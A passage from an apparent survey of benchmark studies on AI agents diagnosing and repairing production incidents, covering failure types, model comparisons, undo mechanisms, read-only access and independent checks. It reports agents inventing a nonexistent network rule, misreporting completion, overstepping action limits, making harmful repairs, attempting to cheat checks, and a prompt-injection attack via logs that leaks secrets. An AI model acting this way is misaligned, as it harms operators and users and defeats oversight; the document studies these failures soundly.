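- **Hard:** performance faults and code defects.

| Model | Online Boutique: easy | Medium | Hard | TrainTicket: easy | Medium | Hard |
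|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87% | 67% | 45% | 88% | 89% | 0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 91% | 73% | 58% | 73% | 56% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 92% | 72% | 57% | 80% | 61% | 22% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 87% | 46% | 44% | 79% | 63% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 92% | 53% | 27% | 88% | 57% | 0% |
| Mean of all eleven | 77% | 53% | 33% | 67% | 47% | 6% |

The hard cases in TrainTicket are performance faults that the researchers made with ChaosBlade, a tool that can load a processor or delay network traffic. The services look healthy, and the slowness spreads through many of them. Six of the eleven models diagnosed none of these cases.

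Those zeros are weak evidence of how well agents find defects, because the cases contain no bug or wrong setting. Clark and colleagues criticise this use of ChaosBlade for that reason. The cases do test whether an agent can trace slowness to its origin. GPT-5 could not, although it solved 89% of the medium cases on the same application.

In Online Boutique, the hard group includes code defects, but there is no separate rate for them. The typical mistake was to misread the effect of a bug as a shortage of resources. A loop that never pauses uses a lot of processor time, and so does heavy load. To tell them apart, the agent has to read the source code, which it can do with two of the 12 tools. Some agents didn't read it, and others read it but still blamed the load.

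In one case, the slowest tenth of requests to the product catalogue went from taking at least 2 milliseconds to at least 4 seconds, with no errors in the logs. The cause was a function that pauses for three seconds. The agent correctly diagnosed an artificial delay in the code without opening the code, but it had received a list of possible fault types that included artificial delays. An engineer on call has no such list, so this guess would be harder in production.

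The application also affects the results, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the fault. GLM-5.1 scored 18 points lower on easy faults in the larger application. Kim and colleagues found that all five models had their lowest rate of perfect diagnoses on the Market service in OpenRCA's recorded incidents. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, got 6.1% there and 19.9% on Bank. OpenRCA labels its incidents with 28 reasons for failure, but the study breaks down accuracy only by service, so we can't tell whether Market has harder faults or is a harder system to investigate.

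### Wrong settings

Kubernetes itself reports some wrong settings. If a deployment specifies a program version that doesn't exist, the container never starts and Kubernetes records an event saying why. Many of the easy faults in *Cloud-OpsBench* are like this, and six of the eleven models solved at least 78% of the easy cases on both applications. In some of the remaining mistakes, models confuse similar faults, such as a wrong image name and a failure to look up the image server's address.

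The port example is harder because Kubernetes reports no error, and an agent may look up only one of the two values it has to compare.

In a similar case from TrainTicket, the log-in service tried to reach its database on port 34001. The agent saw refused connections, tested the address, found it unreachable and correctly reported a wrong port. But it never looked up the correct port, 3306, which it needed for the repair. The test also didn't prove that the port was wrong, because a database that had shut down would have refused the connection too.

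To measure such gaps, the researchers listed the facts needed to confirm each fault, three per case on average, and accepted any command that revealed them. GPT-5 diagnosed 89% of the medium TrainTicket cases correctly but collected all the necessary facts in only 24%. In at least 65% of the cases, it was right without complete evidence. This figure covers quotas and stopped Kubernetes components as well as wrong settings.

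The researchers checked 100 correct but incomplete runs by three models across all kinds of fault. The list of facts had been too strict in only five of them, where the agent had proved the diagnosis in a way the list didn't recognise. In 73, the agent had stopped at a revealing log message or event without checking the setting or component behind it. In the other 22, it had guessed from evidence that fitted several faults.

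The main weakness also depends on the model. On Online Boutique, GPT-5 collected all the facts and still gave a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases, compared with 21.7% for Qwen3-14B, a much smaller model. Small models more often fail to draw the right conclusion from the evidence, while GPT-5 more often stops before it has the evidence.

Agents can also create misleading evidence. Some tested a connection on the wrong port and treated the refusal as a symptom of the incident. In the port example, user-service always refuses connections on port 8080, whether or not users can log in. Agents also overlook evidence when the clue is that something is missing. When Kubernetes can't match a service to any containers, its list of destinations for that service is empty, and some agents took the empty list to mean they had found nothing.

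### A disk that returns read errors

A latent sector error is a damaged spot on a disk that nobody notices until a program tries to read it. In SREGym's version, a disk on one machine intermittently returns errors. The MongoDB databases on that machine can't read their files and crash with "read: input/output error".

Clark and colleagues ran this problem nine times without noise, three times each with Stratus, Claude Code and Codex. No diagnosis scored above 0.22, or two yes answers on the judge's nine-question checklist. All nine scored zero on the three questions about the nature of the fault.

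The agents had seen the input/output errors but blamed the software above the disk. In some diagnoses, they blamed dropped connections from memcached, a program that keeps frequently used data in memory. In others, they claimed that users' requests had overwhelmed memcached, or that the application should have handled the error more gracefully. The application may need better error handling, but that wouldn't make the disk readable.

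None of the agents proposed examining the disk. An engineer would normally look for disk errors in the operating system's log with `dmesg` and check the disk's health record with `smartctl`. It is unclear what these commands would have shown, because SREGym imitates disk faults in software, by making reads fail or by marking parts of a virtual disk as bad. The physical disk was presumably sound, so `smartctl` might have found nothing wrong.

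The agents could also have checked which machine each failing database ran on. If the same database software works on other machines and fails only on this one, the software is probably not the cause. An agent can make this comparison without access to the disk, but it has to consider that the machine may be at fault. The agents read a real message and attributed it entirely to the application, so this failure combines misread evidence with an early stop.

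The three agents failed all nine attempts at this hardware problem, which suggests a consistent weakness. But one problem can't show how agents handle hardware faults in general, and these agents ran on only two models, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

### Overload that outlasts its trigger

In a *metastable failure*, a brief disturbance overloads a system, and the system's own reaction then keeps it overloaded. Removing the disturbance doesn't help.

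Clark and colleagues built one such failure into Hotel Reservation, an imitation booking site. Services there give up on a call after 50 milliseconds and retry it up to 30 times. The site receives 3,000 requests per second, which it can just about handle. Then the benchmark briefly puts the processors under stress, and calls begin to time out. If each request leads to one call and every attempt fails, the number of calls per second can grow to

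3,000 × (1 + 30) = 93,000

In a retry storm, the services stay busy with retries after the stress ends because the retries also time out and cause more retries.

SREGym's metastable problems combine a fault in the application, such as in the retry setting, with another fault, a limit on processor time or memory that leaves the system with too little spare capacity. The limit causes no error messages or failed traces, so an agent finds it only by reading the deployment's configuration.

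Agents reliably found the fault in the application but almost never found the limit. Codex found the limit in one run, but blamed it for everything and dismissed the application's setting as a side effect. No agent ever explained how the two faults worked together. As in the disk case, the agents stopped once they had an explanation for the visible symptoms.

The agents still repaired some of these failures by correcting the application's setting and restarting the services. The restart clears the backlog of retries, so the system can recover even if the agent doesn't know why it was stuck. This may be one reason why Claude Code repaired so many of the new kinds of failure without diagnosing them. Since the agents rarely discovered the limit, they presumably left it in place, and the system would again have little spare capacity when traffic next surged.

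Another metastable problem involves garbage collection, in which a program pauses some of its work to free memory it no longer needs. The `GOGC` setting controls how often programs written in Go do this. Here it is so low that all the services collect garbage constantly, on machines with little spare capacity.

In one run, the agent never looked at `GOGC`. It saw in the traces that calls from the front end to the profile service took about 300 milliseconds, while the profile service finished its own work in microseconds. It concluded that the network caused the difference and reported that a rule made with the Linux tool `tc netem` was delaying traffic by about 150 milliseconds in each direction, though no such rule existed.

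The agent misread evidence rather than inventing it, since the trace and the gap in it were both real. But a request can also lose time waiting for a busy program to accept it. The agent apparently halved the gap to get 150 milliseconds, which made a guess look like a measurement. Engineers use `tc netem` mostly to imitate slow networks in tests, so the agent may have been guessing how someone would build such a benchmark.

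The agent could have quickly caught the mistake by listing the network rules or looking at calls between other services. A rule on the profile service would slow only that service's traffic, while constant garbage collection slows all the services. Instead, the agent proposed repairs to the nonexistent rule and never restarted anything, so the failure continued.

### Several faults at once

Concurrent faults are independent faults that are active at the same time. In one SREGym problem, which is close to the port example, a wrong port breaks a user service in Social Network, and a separate scheduling mistake prevents a monitoring component from starting. The monitoring component stands out in a list of containers because Kubernetes marks it as waiting, but users don't notice its absence. The wrong port is less conspicuous, but the agent has to fix it first because it makes users' requests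 fail.

Clark and colleagues say that when several faults combine, agents tend to find only part of the explanation, which is another case of stopping early. The greedy approach is especially risky here because finding one real fault makes the investigation seem complete.

Concurrent faults also make the evidence harder to sort. One fault can hide another's symptoms, and an alert may fit either fault. In SRE-Marathon, the software around the model causes some of the confusion. The program that runs the ReAct agent files every new alert under the first unresolved incident before the model sees the alert. Keep-agent keeps an incident open for the whole run, so a second fault in the same service goes under the first fault's incident. The benchmark matches each incident to only one fault, so the agent gets no credit for the other.

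The ReAct agent repaired far more in the short runs mentioned earlier. Tian and colleagues also report how it did at the other steps, again with Kimi K2.5:

| Faults per run | Runs | Alerts grouped correctly | Cause located | Repaired | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 80.0% | 20.0% | 50.0% | 16.7% |
| 10 | 6 | 72.8% | 28.3% | 18.3% | 6.7% |
| About 60 | 3 | 69.4% | 7.9% | 0.6% | 0.0% |

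As the number of faults grew, grouping hardly got worse, but the repair rate fell sharply. Worse diagnosis doesn't explain the drop between five and ten faults, because the agent located a slightly larger share of causes with ten. With ten faults, the agent most often (56%) acted on the right service but failed to repair it. With five, it repaired many more faults than it located. Some of these repairs may have followed a roughly correct diagnosis, which doesn't count under the benchmark's strict localization rule.

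The differences in the table may not be due to load, because the short and long runs also used different clusters, software releases, fault schedules and intervals between turns. Only the long runs set a deadline for each repair, and an agent with only one fault to handle might also miss that deadline.

The choice of faults also matters a great deal. On Astronomy Shop, the ReAct agent scored 20.1, 17.0 and 7.3 in three long runs with different schedules, one of them on a different cluster. That 12.8-point range is almost as large as the difference between the average scores with five faults (38.9) and about sixty (25.4). The schedules matter less for repair. The agent repaired between 1.7% and 5.1% of faults in those three runs, far below 50%, so something other than the choice of faults must explain most of the drop. The experiment can't show whether the cause was the number of faults or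 the time available to repair them.

### One cause behind several failures

Correlated failures share a cause, such as a machine or a database, but from outside they look like separate faults in several components at about the same time. An agent that treats them as separate incidents will try several repairs where one would do, and perhaps none of them will address the cause.

SREGym includes such failures but gives no average for them. The nearest evidence comes from TrainTicket in *Cloud-OpsBench*, where many services depend on one MySQL database. When the database failed, the services that used it logged errors, and agents sometimes blamed those services. They made the same mistake with the gateway that directs traffic to the services. In both cases, the agents described the problem roughly correctly but mistook a symptom for the cause.

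The scores for Qwen3.5-Plus show this pattern. Across all TrainTicket faults, not only those in shared components, it named the right type of fault in 79% of cases but got both the type and the component right in only 64%. In the remaining 15%, it got the type right but not the component. On Online Boutique, the more common mistake was to get the component right but not the type. GPT-5 named the right component there in 86% of cases but got both right in only 68%.

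An agent can look for a shared cause by comparing the services that fail with those that still work. If every failing service uses one database and every working service uses another, the first database is the likely cause. Reading one failing service's logs more closely won't reveal this pattern.

### Which failures researchers have measured for each kind of fault

In the table below, "seen" means that researchers describe the failure but give no rate for that kind of fault. An empty cell means that none of the four studies discussed here measured the failure, so agents may still fail that way. For instance, the column for false completion claims is empty because no study has compared agents' reports with the outcome for each kind of fault.

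| Kind of fault | Invented evidence | Misread evidence | Early stop | Omission | False completion claim | Harmful remediation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code bug | | Seen: slow code taken for overload | Seen: source code never opened | | | |
| Wrong setting | | Seen: agent's own failed test taken for a symptom | At least 65% of medium TrainTicket cases, including some other faults (GPT-5) | | | |
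| Hardware fault | | 9 of 9 disk-error runs | 9 of 9 disk-error runs | | | |
| Metastable failure | | Seen: garbage collection taken for network delay | All runs: none explained both faults together | Seen: capacity limit apparently left in place | | |
| Concurrent faults | | | Seen: only part of the explanation found | 34% of faults located but not acted on (Keep-agent, Kimi K2.5) | | 22% of actions on services the fault could not affect (ReAct, Kimi K2.5) |
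| Correlated failures | | Seen: services blamed for a shared database's fault | | | | |

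## What reduces these failures?

A company that wants fewer of these failures can switch to a better model, change the rest of the agent, or limit what the agent may do. Better models have brought the largest measured gains, but success rates alone don't show which failures became rarer.

### Is the model or the design to blame?

The five models that Kim and colleagues tested differed in developer, price and ability, but all of them often misread data and skipped something relevant. The researchers therefore consider the controller and executor design that the models shared to be the main bottleneck.

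But this experiment used only one design, so it can't show how a different design would perform. The error rates could also be similar because the incidents are hard for any agent. Other results from the same runs varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote faulty code in 65.5% of its runs, compared with 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini also had a higher rate of perfect diagnoses, at 12.5% compared with 3.9%.

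InfraBench provides evidence for the opposite view. Gao and colleagues ran five models in Claude Code:

| Model in Claude Code | Mean score | Attempts that passed every check |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 89.2% | 28 of 36 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.1% | 26 of 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80.2% | 23 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 77.2% | 23 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.6% | 13 of 36 |

All five models ran in the same program, with the same tasks, instructions and type of machine, so most of the 37-point range must come from the models themselves. Fable and Sonnet are different product lines, but within the Sonnet line alone, the score rose almost 25 points from Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5. A better model does not always cost more to run. Grok 4.5, in Cursor's program, came second overall with 84.3%, at an estimated cost of $15 for all its attempts. Fable 5 cost $58, and Gemini 3.5 Flash cost $194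 and scored 72.1%.

Both studies could be right, because InfraBench scores finished work while Kim and colleagues count mistakes along the way. A stronger model may still misread a metric but then notice the mistake. In InfraBench, all 18 agent-model pairs left some cleanup undone, so changing the model did not remove this failure. Because the pairs ran in five different programs, a single faulty design can't explain it either.

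SREGym allows a more direct comparison because Clark and colleagues ran one agent with two models and one model in two agents. The table shows how often each combination of agent and model got both the diagnosis and the repair right.

| Agent and model | No noise | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 60.7% | 53.7% |
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 54.8% | 39.6% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 27.4% | 26.7% |

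Without noise, changing the model in Stratus made a 27-point difference, while changing the agent with Sonnet 4.6 made a 6-point difference. With noise, the differences were 13 and 14 points, so the agent mattered about as much as the model. Two models and two agents are too few to establish a general rule, but they show that both choices can matter.

Models have improved since then, and *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer combinations of agent and model, including GLM-5.3 in Claude Code. The benchmark has 20 incidents in three applications: an online shop, a business management system and an imitation of the chat service Slack. The best combination passed 64.3% of its attempts. This figure isn't comparable with SREGym's, because the incidents differ and the checks are stricter, but newer models evidently still fail often. Some failures were unrelated to skill,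 because a model's cybersecurity safeguards sometimes made it refuse the work. Fu and colleagues counted a refusal as a failure if it persisted after three retries.

### Better prompts and better communication

The easiest change to make to an agent is a new prompt. Kim and colleagues tested two prompts on Claude Sonnet 4, using 70 Bank incidents. The prompt that asked for hypotheses widened the search but did not reduce misreading. The other prompt described the most common errors and told the model to avoid them. The model acknowledged these warnings in its reasoning but still made the same errors.

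Neither prompt meaningfully improved the diagnoses. This is weak evidence about accuracy, since Sonnet 4 had diagnosed only 4.4% of Bank incidents perfectly, or about three in 70, so a small gain would have been hard to see. The misreading also continued, which is more informative. Kim and colleagues conclude that it is "a structural property of the generation process". If so, it comes from how the model produces text, which fits poorly with their claim that the agent design is to blame.

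More specific instructions may work better than general warnings. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that investigates alarms for Amazon's Kiro. The agent has 107 playbooks, each for one situation. Its prompt contains only an index of them, and it opens a playbook when an alarm matches. According to Somarouthu, putting the full text in the prompt stops working at about the tenth playbook, because the instructions for other alarms fill the context. Engineers' corrections go into every later session. This is a team's account of its own system, without a controlled comparison. Playbooks also can't help with a kind of incident that nobody has written up.

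Kim and colleagues had more success improving communication between the controller and the executor. In their new version, the controller sends the executor its full analysis and the overall goal. The executor returns its code and complete output, including error messages, along with its summary, so the controller can detect when the code did not follow its instructions. Communication errors fell by about 15 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 14 for GPT-5 mini.

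The effect on accuracy was much smaller. Out of 41 Bank incidents, perfect diagnoses rose from 0 to 2 for GPT-5 mini, from 1 to 3 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 2 to 3 for Solar Pro 2. Differences this small could easily be chance. Gemini's gain is especially hard to attribute to better communication, because it made almost no communication errors before the change. The change is still worth making, since runs took 22% less time and used slightly fewer tokens in total.

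### One pass or many steps?

An agent that works in a loop should do better than a model that answers at once, because it can follow up on what it finds. The Waterloo study, *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, compared the two approaches using the same models, faults and alerts. The table shows how often a model's first three explanations included the correct fault on the smaller of the two systems, where guessing would succeed 6% of the time.

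| Model | Answering at once | ReAct loop | Planning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (32B) | 36% | 35% | 30% |
| Qwen 3 (4B) | 34% | 29% | 3% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 29% | 31% | 29% |
| Command R+ (104B) | 27% | 26% | 20% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 10% | 9% | 1% |

The ReAct loop hardly helped, and planning first made most models worse. The two smallest models did badly with a plan mainly because they couldn't complete the procedure. Qwen 3 (4B) hit a technical error, such as the step limit, in 87% of those runs, and Llama 3.2 did in 77%. On the larger system, the ReAct loop helped both Qwen models a little, but no model scored above 9%.

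Working in steps helped more with tracing how a fault had spread. On the smaller system, at least one of Llama 3.3's three explanations had a valid path in 61% of cases when it answered immediately, 73% in the ReAct loop and 78% with a plan. The loop made this model look up connections it might otherwise have guessed.

These results don't justify replacing an agent with a single question to a model, because the models that answered at once received every alert and the complete system map, so they couldn't fail by looking in the wrong place. In practice, 68.5 gigabytes of telemetry won't fit in a prompt, and the Waterloo researchers say that large systems require step-by-step exploration. The study shows that a loop doesn't make a weak model reason better about evidence it already has, though stronger models may gain more from one.

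### A rule table that beat most agents

Runbook, the rule-based program in SRE-Marathon, opens one incident for each affected service and looks up the alert in a fixed table. If requests fail or are slow, it rolls the service back to its previous version. If no copy of a service is available, it starts more copies, and if a container keeps crashing, it restarts that container. Runbook also takes the cause it reports from the table.

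Tian and colleagues tested nine methods that use a language model, each with two models. Only one of these 18 combinations, Keep-agent with Kimi K2.5, scored higher than Runbook (41.3 versus 33.5 out of 100). Claude Code and Codex scored between 8.1 and 20.4.

Runbook grouped alerts correctly for 65.8% of faults and located 36.4%, but it repaired hardly any, and users fared slightly worse with it than with no agent. The result is therefore better evidence about grouping alerts and naming causes than about helping users. Tian and colleagues also chose inexpensive models and gave them less than two minutes per turn, so a model such as Fable 5 might easily beat the rule table.

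A comparison between Keep-agent and RAG is more useful for someone designing an agent. Both make one model call per turn, with the same prompt instructions, telemetry retrieval and answer format. In RAG, the model groups the alerts, while in Keep-agent, fixed rules group most of them by the service or other object named in the alert, and the model handles the rest. Using the rules raised the score from 23.5 to 41.3 with Kimi K2.5 and from 8.2 to 31.3 with GPT-5.6 Luna. The rules also helped with the next step, locating the causes. Luna located 31.3% of them in Keep-agent and 10.5% in RAG. This is the best evidence here that an agent's design can matter more than a modest change of model.

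More elaborate designs don't always help. ORBIT has the same tools as the simple ReAct agent, plus a saved agenda, a record of its actions and a memory for lessons. With Kimi K2.5, ORBIT scored 25.6 and the ReAct agent scored 25.4. With Luna, ORBIT scored almost ten points higher than the ReAct agent. ORBIT repaired nothing with either model.

### Undoing a failed repair

Stratus, the specialised agent in SREGym, can reverse its changes if a repair makes things worse. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, define how bad the state of a system is with a severity score:

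μ = *w*₁ × alerts + *w*₂ × missed service targets + *w*₃ × unhealthy machines

The weights *w* are positive, and a system that is completely down has infinite severity. Suppose that all the weights are 1 and that the wrong port has caused two alerts and one missed target, so μ = 3. (The numbers are invented.) Stratus would then proceed as follows:

1. It locks the system against its other agents, so that only one of them can make changes at a time. The agents that detect and diagnose faults can only read.
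2. It records the current state and its severity, 3.
3. Its repair agent runs up to 20 commands. Here it wrongly changes the forwarding port to 8080 and then installs a different version of user-service that can't start. Before each change, Stratus saves the old state on a stack, a list in which the newest entry is on top.
4. It measures the severity again. The containers that can't start have caused two more alerts, so μ = 5.
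5. Because 5 is greater than 3, an undo agent works through the stack from the top. It restores the old version of user-service first and the old port, 9999, second.
6. The repair agent tries again with a new theory. It sets the port to 9090, the severity drops to 0, and Stratus keeps the change.

Chen and colleagues prove that, under this procedure, the severity after each attempt never exceeds its starting value. The proof assumes that undo restores the earlier state exactly and that no other agent changes the system in the meantime. Severity can still rise during an attempt to a level users would notice. In one of their examples, a failed upgrade raises it from 15 to 24 and then to 30 before Stratus restores it to 15.

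The published rule also keeps any repair that leaves the severity unchanged. If the agent had only changed the port from 9999 to 8080, log-ins would still fail and the severity would still be 3, but the rule would keep the useless change. The score covers only alerts, targets and machines, so a repair that quietly disables a security program could look like an improvement.

Stratus blocks commands that it can't reverse or replaces them with safer ones, for instance by moving a file to a backup disk instead of deleting it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their rules may miss some destructive commands, and that it is hard to restore data inside an application or undo contact with outside systems. For example, restoring the server settings won't recall e-mails that an agent has sent to customers about an outage.

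Retrying can also do harm when the first attempt worked, so an agent should check whether an action took effect before repeating it. *UndoBench* (2026) tests agents on operations that take effect just before the confirmation is lost. It classes creating a release tag in Git as reversible, a wire transfer as possible to compensate for, and an urgent page to an engineer as irreversible. An agent that assumes the page failed will page the engineer twice, because the paging tool doesn't recognise duplicates. But the transfer carries a key that lets the payment system ignore a repeat.

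It is unclear how much undo contributes to successful repairs. Chen and colleagues report that Stratus, using GPT-4o and other models of that time, repaired at least 1.5 times as many problems as earlier agents on AIOpsLab and ITBench, and they call undo and retry key to this result. But part of ITBench is a poor test because it can reward blind restarts. In SREGym, Clark and colleagues credit undo for Stratus's top repair rate of 78.5%. Claude Code, using the same model without an undo mechanism, reached 75.6%, or eight fewer repairs in 270 runs.

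Stratus's repair rate fell to 61.1% with noise, while Claude Code's stayed at about 76%. The severity score may partly explain this. A passing disturbance that begins during a correct repair can raise the score, and Stratus may then undo the repair. If a disturbance ends during a useless repair, the score falls and the repair looks successful. Measuring severity several times over a few minutes would reduce this problem but leave harmful changes in place for longer.

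### Read-only access and approval

Giving an agent read-only access prevents it from making a harmful repair, and the Kiro team mostly works this way. Somarouthu reports that 96.9% of the agent's tool calls only read data, and that the team can require approval for the rest. The agent uses read-only AWS accounts, posts its findings to a ticket and recommends an action. The on-call engineer then decides what to do.

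In one case, an alarm went off at 2:33 on a Sunday morning because a model's responses were stalling. Less than 14 minutes later, the agent posted a diagnosis that linked each claim to the query behind it. In another case, the agent matched every error to the server group that had handled the request and found that 96.5% of the errors came from two groups. An engineer could have done this, but probably not at night across dozens of accounts.

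A single bad command among the other 3.1% could cause an outage, so the 96.9% figure does not measure safety. Somarouthu calls reads "safe, reversible", which is usually true, but the SQLite task in InfraBench shows that opening a damaged database can destroy evidence. Reading logs can also expose the agent to text planted by an attacker. Budichenko's slides in *AI Agents for Incident Response* describe an attack in which such text makes the agent leak passwords or customer data. Read-only access to the cloud account wouldn't prevent this if the agent can read secrets and post messages.

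Read-only access does not improve the diagnosis. The agent can still misread a log or stop too early, and an engineer may carry out the wrong repair on its advice. According to Budichenko's slides, "people rubber-stamp AI suggestions". Approval works best when the agent gives the engineer something easy to check. For example, an engineer can confirm in a minute that "Calls go to port 9999, but the program logged at startup that it listens on 9090", whereas "Restart user-service, which has crashed" is hard to judge at 3 a.m.

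AWS describes a form of approval that also prevents the common mistake of correcting only the repository or only the running system. Its operations agent passes a proposed repair to Kiro, which edits the configuration files or code in a repository and opens a pull request (a proposed change for others to review). A developer reads it, and merging it starts the deployment. In the port example, this would correct both the repository and the running system. But Kiro can write files and run shell commands without asking while it prepares the change, so the developer's approval protects the live service but not the machine Kiro works on.

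Enforcing limits on an agent is more reliable than telling it to stay within them. Fu and colleagues cite a study in which coding agents given vague instructions for operations work overstepped a limit on their actions in 56 to 68% of runs. They also cite DBA-Bench, in which human database administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the problems, compared with 17.9% for the best automated method. In *Incident-Arena*, agents get only the permissions that an incident requires, such as a few specific `kubectl` commands, and have no general credentials for the cluster.

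The main argument against requiring human approval for repairs is the time it takes. Speed is also the best reason for Boris Tane's plan to let agents respond first. The Kiro case partly supports that plan, because a diagnosis was ready before most engineers would have finished logging in and finding the right graphs. A read-only agent can still diagnose quickly, and because it attempts no repairs, it avoids much of Hochstein's worry about engineers who arrive after several have failed. But users still have to wait until someone wakes up and approves the fix.

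Whether the wait is worthwhile depends on how often unsupervised repairs succeed and how much damage the bad ones do. Let *p* be the share of incidents in which the agent's quick repair works, *s* the outage time it saves, *q* the share in which it does harm and *h* the outage time it adds. Acting without approval reduces the total outage time only if

*p* × *s* > *q* × *h*

If an agent succeeds in 75% of incidents and saves 20 minutes each time, it saves an average of 15 minutes per incident. If a bad repair caused a 13-hour interruption, like the disputed one at AWS, then harm in just 2% of incidents would cancel that benefit (0.02 × 780 = 15.6 minutes). These numbers are only illustrative, and they leave out other harms, such as data that may never be recovered. Benchmarks give fair estimates of how often agents succeed, but nobody has published good estimates of how often they cause harm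 in production systems, or how much.

The formula also gives a reason to set different permissions for different actions. Returning a service to its previous version usually has a small *h*, because an engineer can reverse it in minutes. A company might therefore let an agent do this alone at night. Deleting data has a very large *h* and should always need approval.

### Checking the system instead of the agent's report

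A program can check a repair by testing the service, without relying on the agent's own report. *Incident-Arena*, by Fu and colleagues, scores attempts this way and uses no language model in the scoring. Each attempt must pass two sets of checks. After the agent has stopped, the first set measures errors, response times and completed requests during three minutes of new traffic. The second set restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again to see whether the repair holds. It also checks that protected data is intact and that the agent changed only what it was allowed to change.

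Checks can be wrong, so Fu and colleagues tested that theirs accepted a known good repair and rejected an attempt that did nothing. They also had other agents try to cheat each task, because an agent may be more likely to cheat if it can fool the check. A company could test its own checks the same way on a copy of its service.

Such checks would catch some of the recurring failures far better than others:

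| Failure | What checks of the system would catch | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Invented or misread evidence | A repair that fails because of it | A false explanation followed by a working repair |
| Early stop | A second fault that still affects users | A hidden fault, such as too little spare capacity |
| Omission | Any duty for which someone has written a check | Duties that nobody thought of |
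| False completion claim | "Log-ins work" when they don't | "I read every log" when the agent didn't |
| Harmful remediation | Lasting damage to services and data under test | Lost logs, or an outage that ended before the check |

Many successful repairs in SREGym followed a wrong diagnosis, so a team that checked only the system would often record a wrong cause with a working repair. Someone has to check the diagnosis too. At LaunchDarkly, which sells software for managing new features, one agent investigates an alert and writes a repair plan, and a separate *validator* agent rechecks the evidence before the work can continue. The validator should catch an invented log line if it searches the logs itself. It is less likely to catch a misreading, because a second model may misread the same line in the same way. The Kiro team tries to reduce this risk by putting difficult questions to models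 from three developers and gathering more evidence when the models disagree.

Checks are also harder to write for a real outage than for a benchmark. Fu and colleagues know which setting they broke, so their program can check it directly. An engineer handling a real outage doesn't know what broke, and can test only whether users' requests succeed and the system looks healthy. Triggering the fault again is also risky, and few companies would send a flood of requests to a booking site that has just recovered from one.

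Log-in tests can miss an incomplete repair, even when they are repeated after a restart. In the port example, user-service would pass them all even if the agent had forgotten to correct the repository. A useful check would compare the repository with the running system, or deploy the application from the repository to a test cluster and try to log in there.
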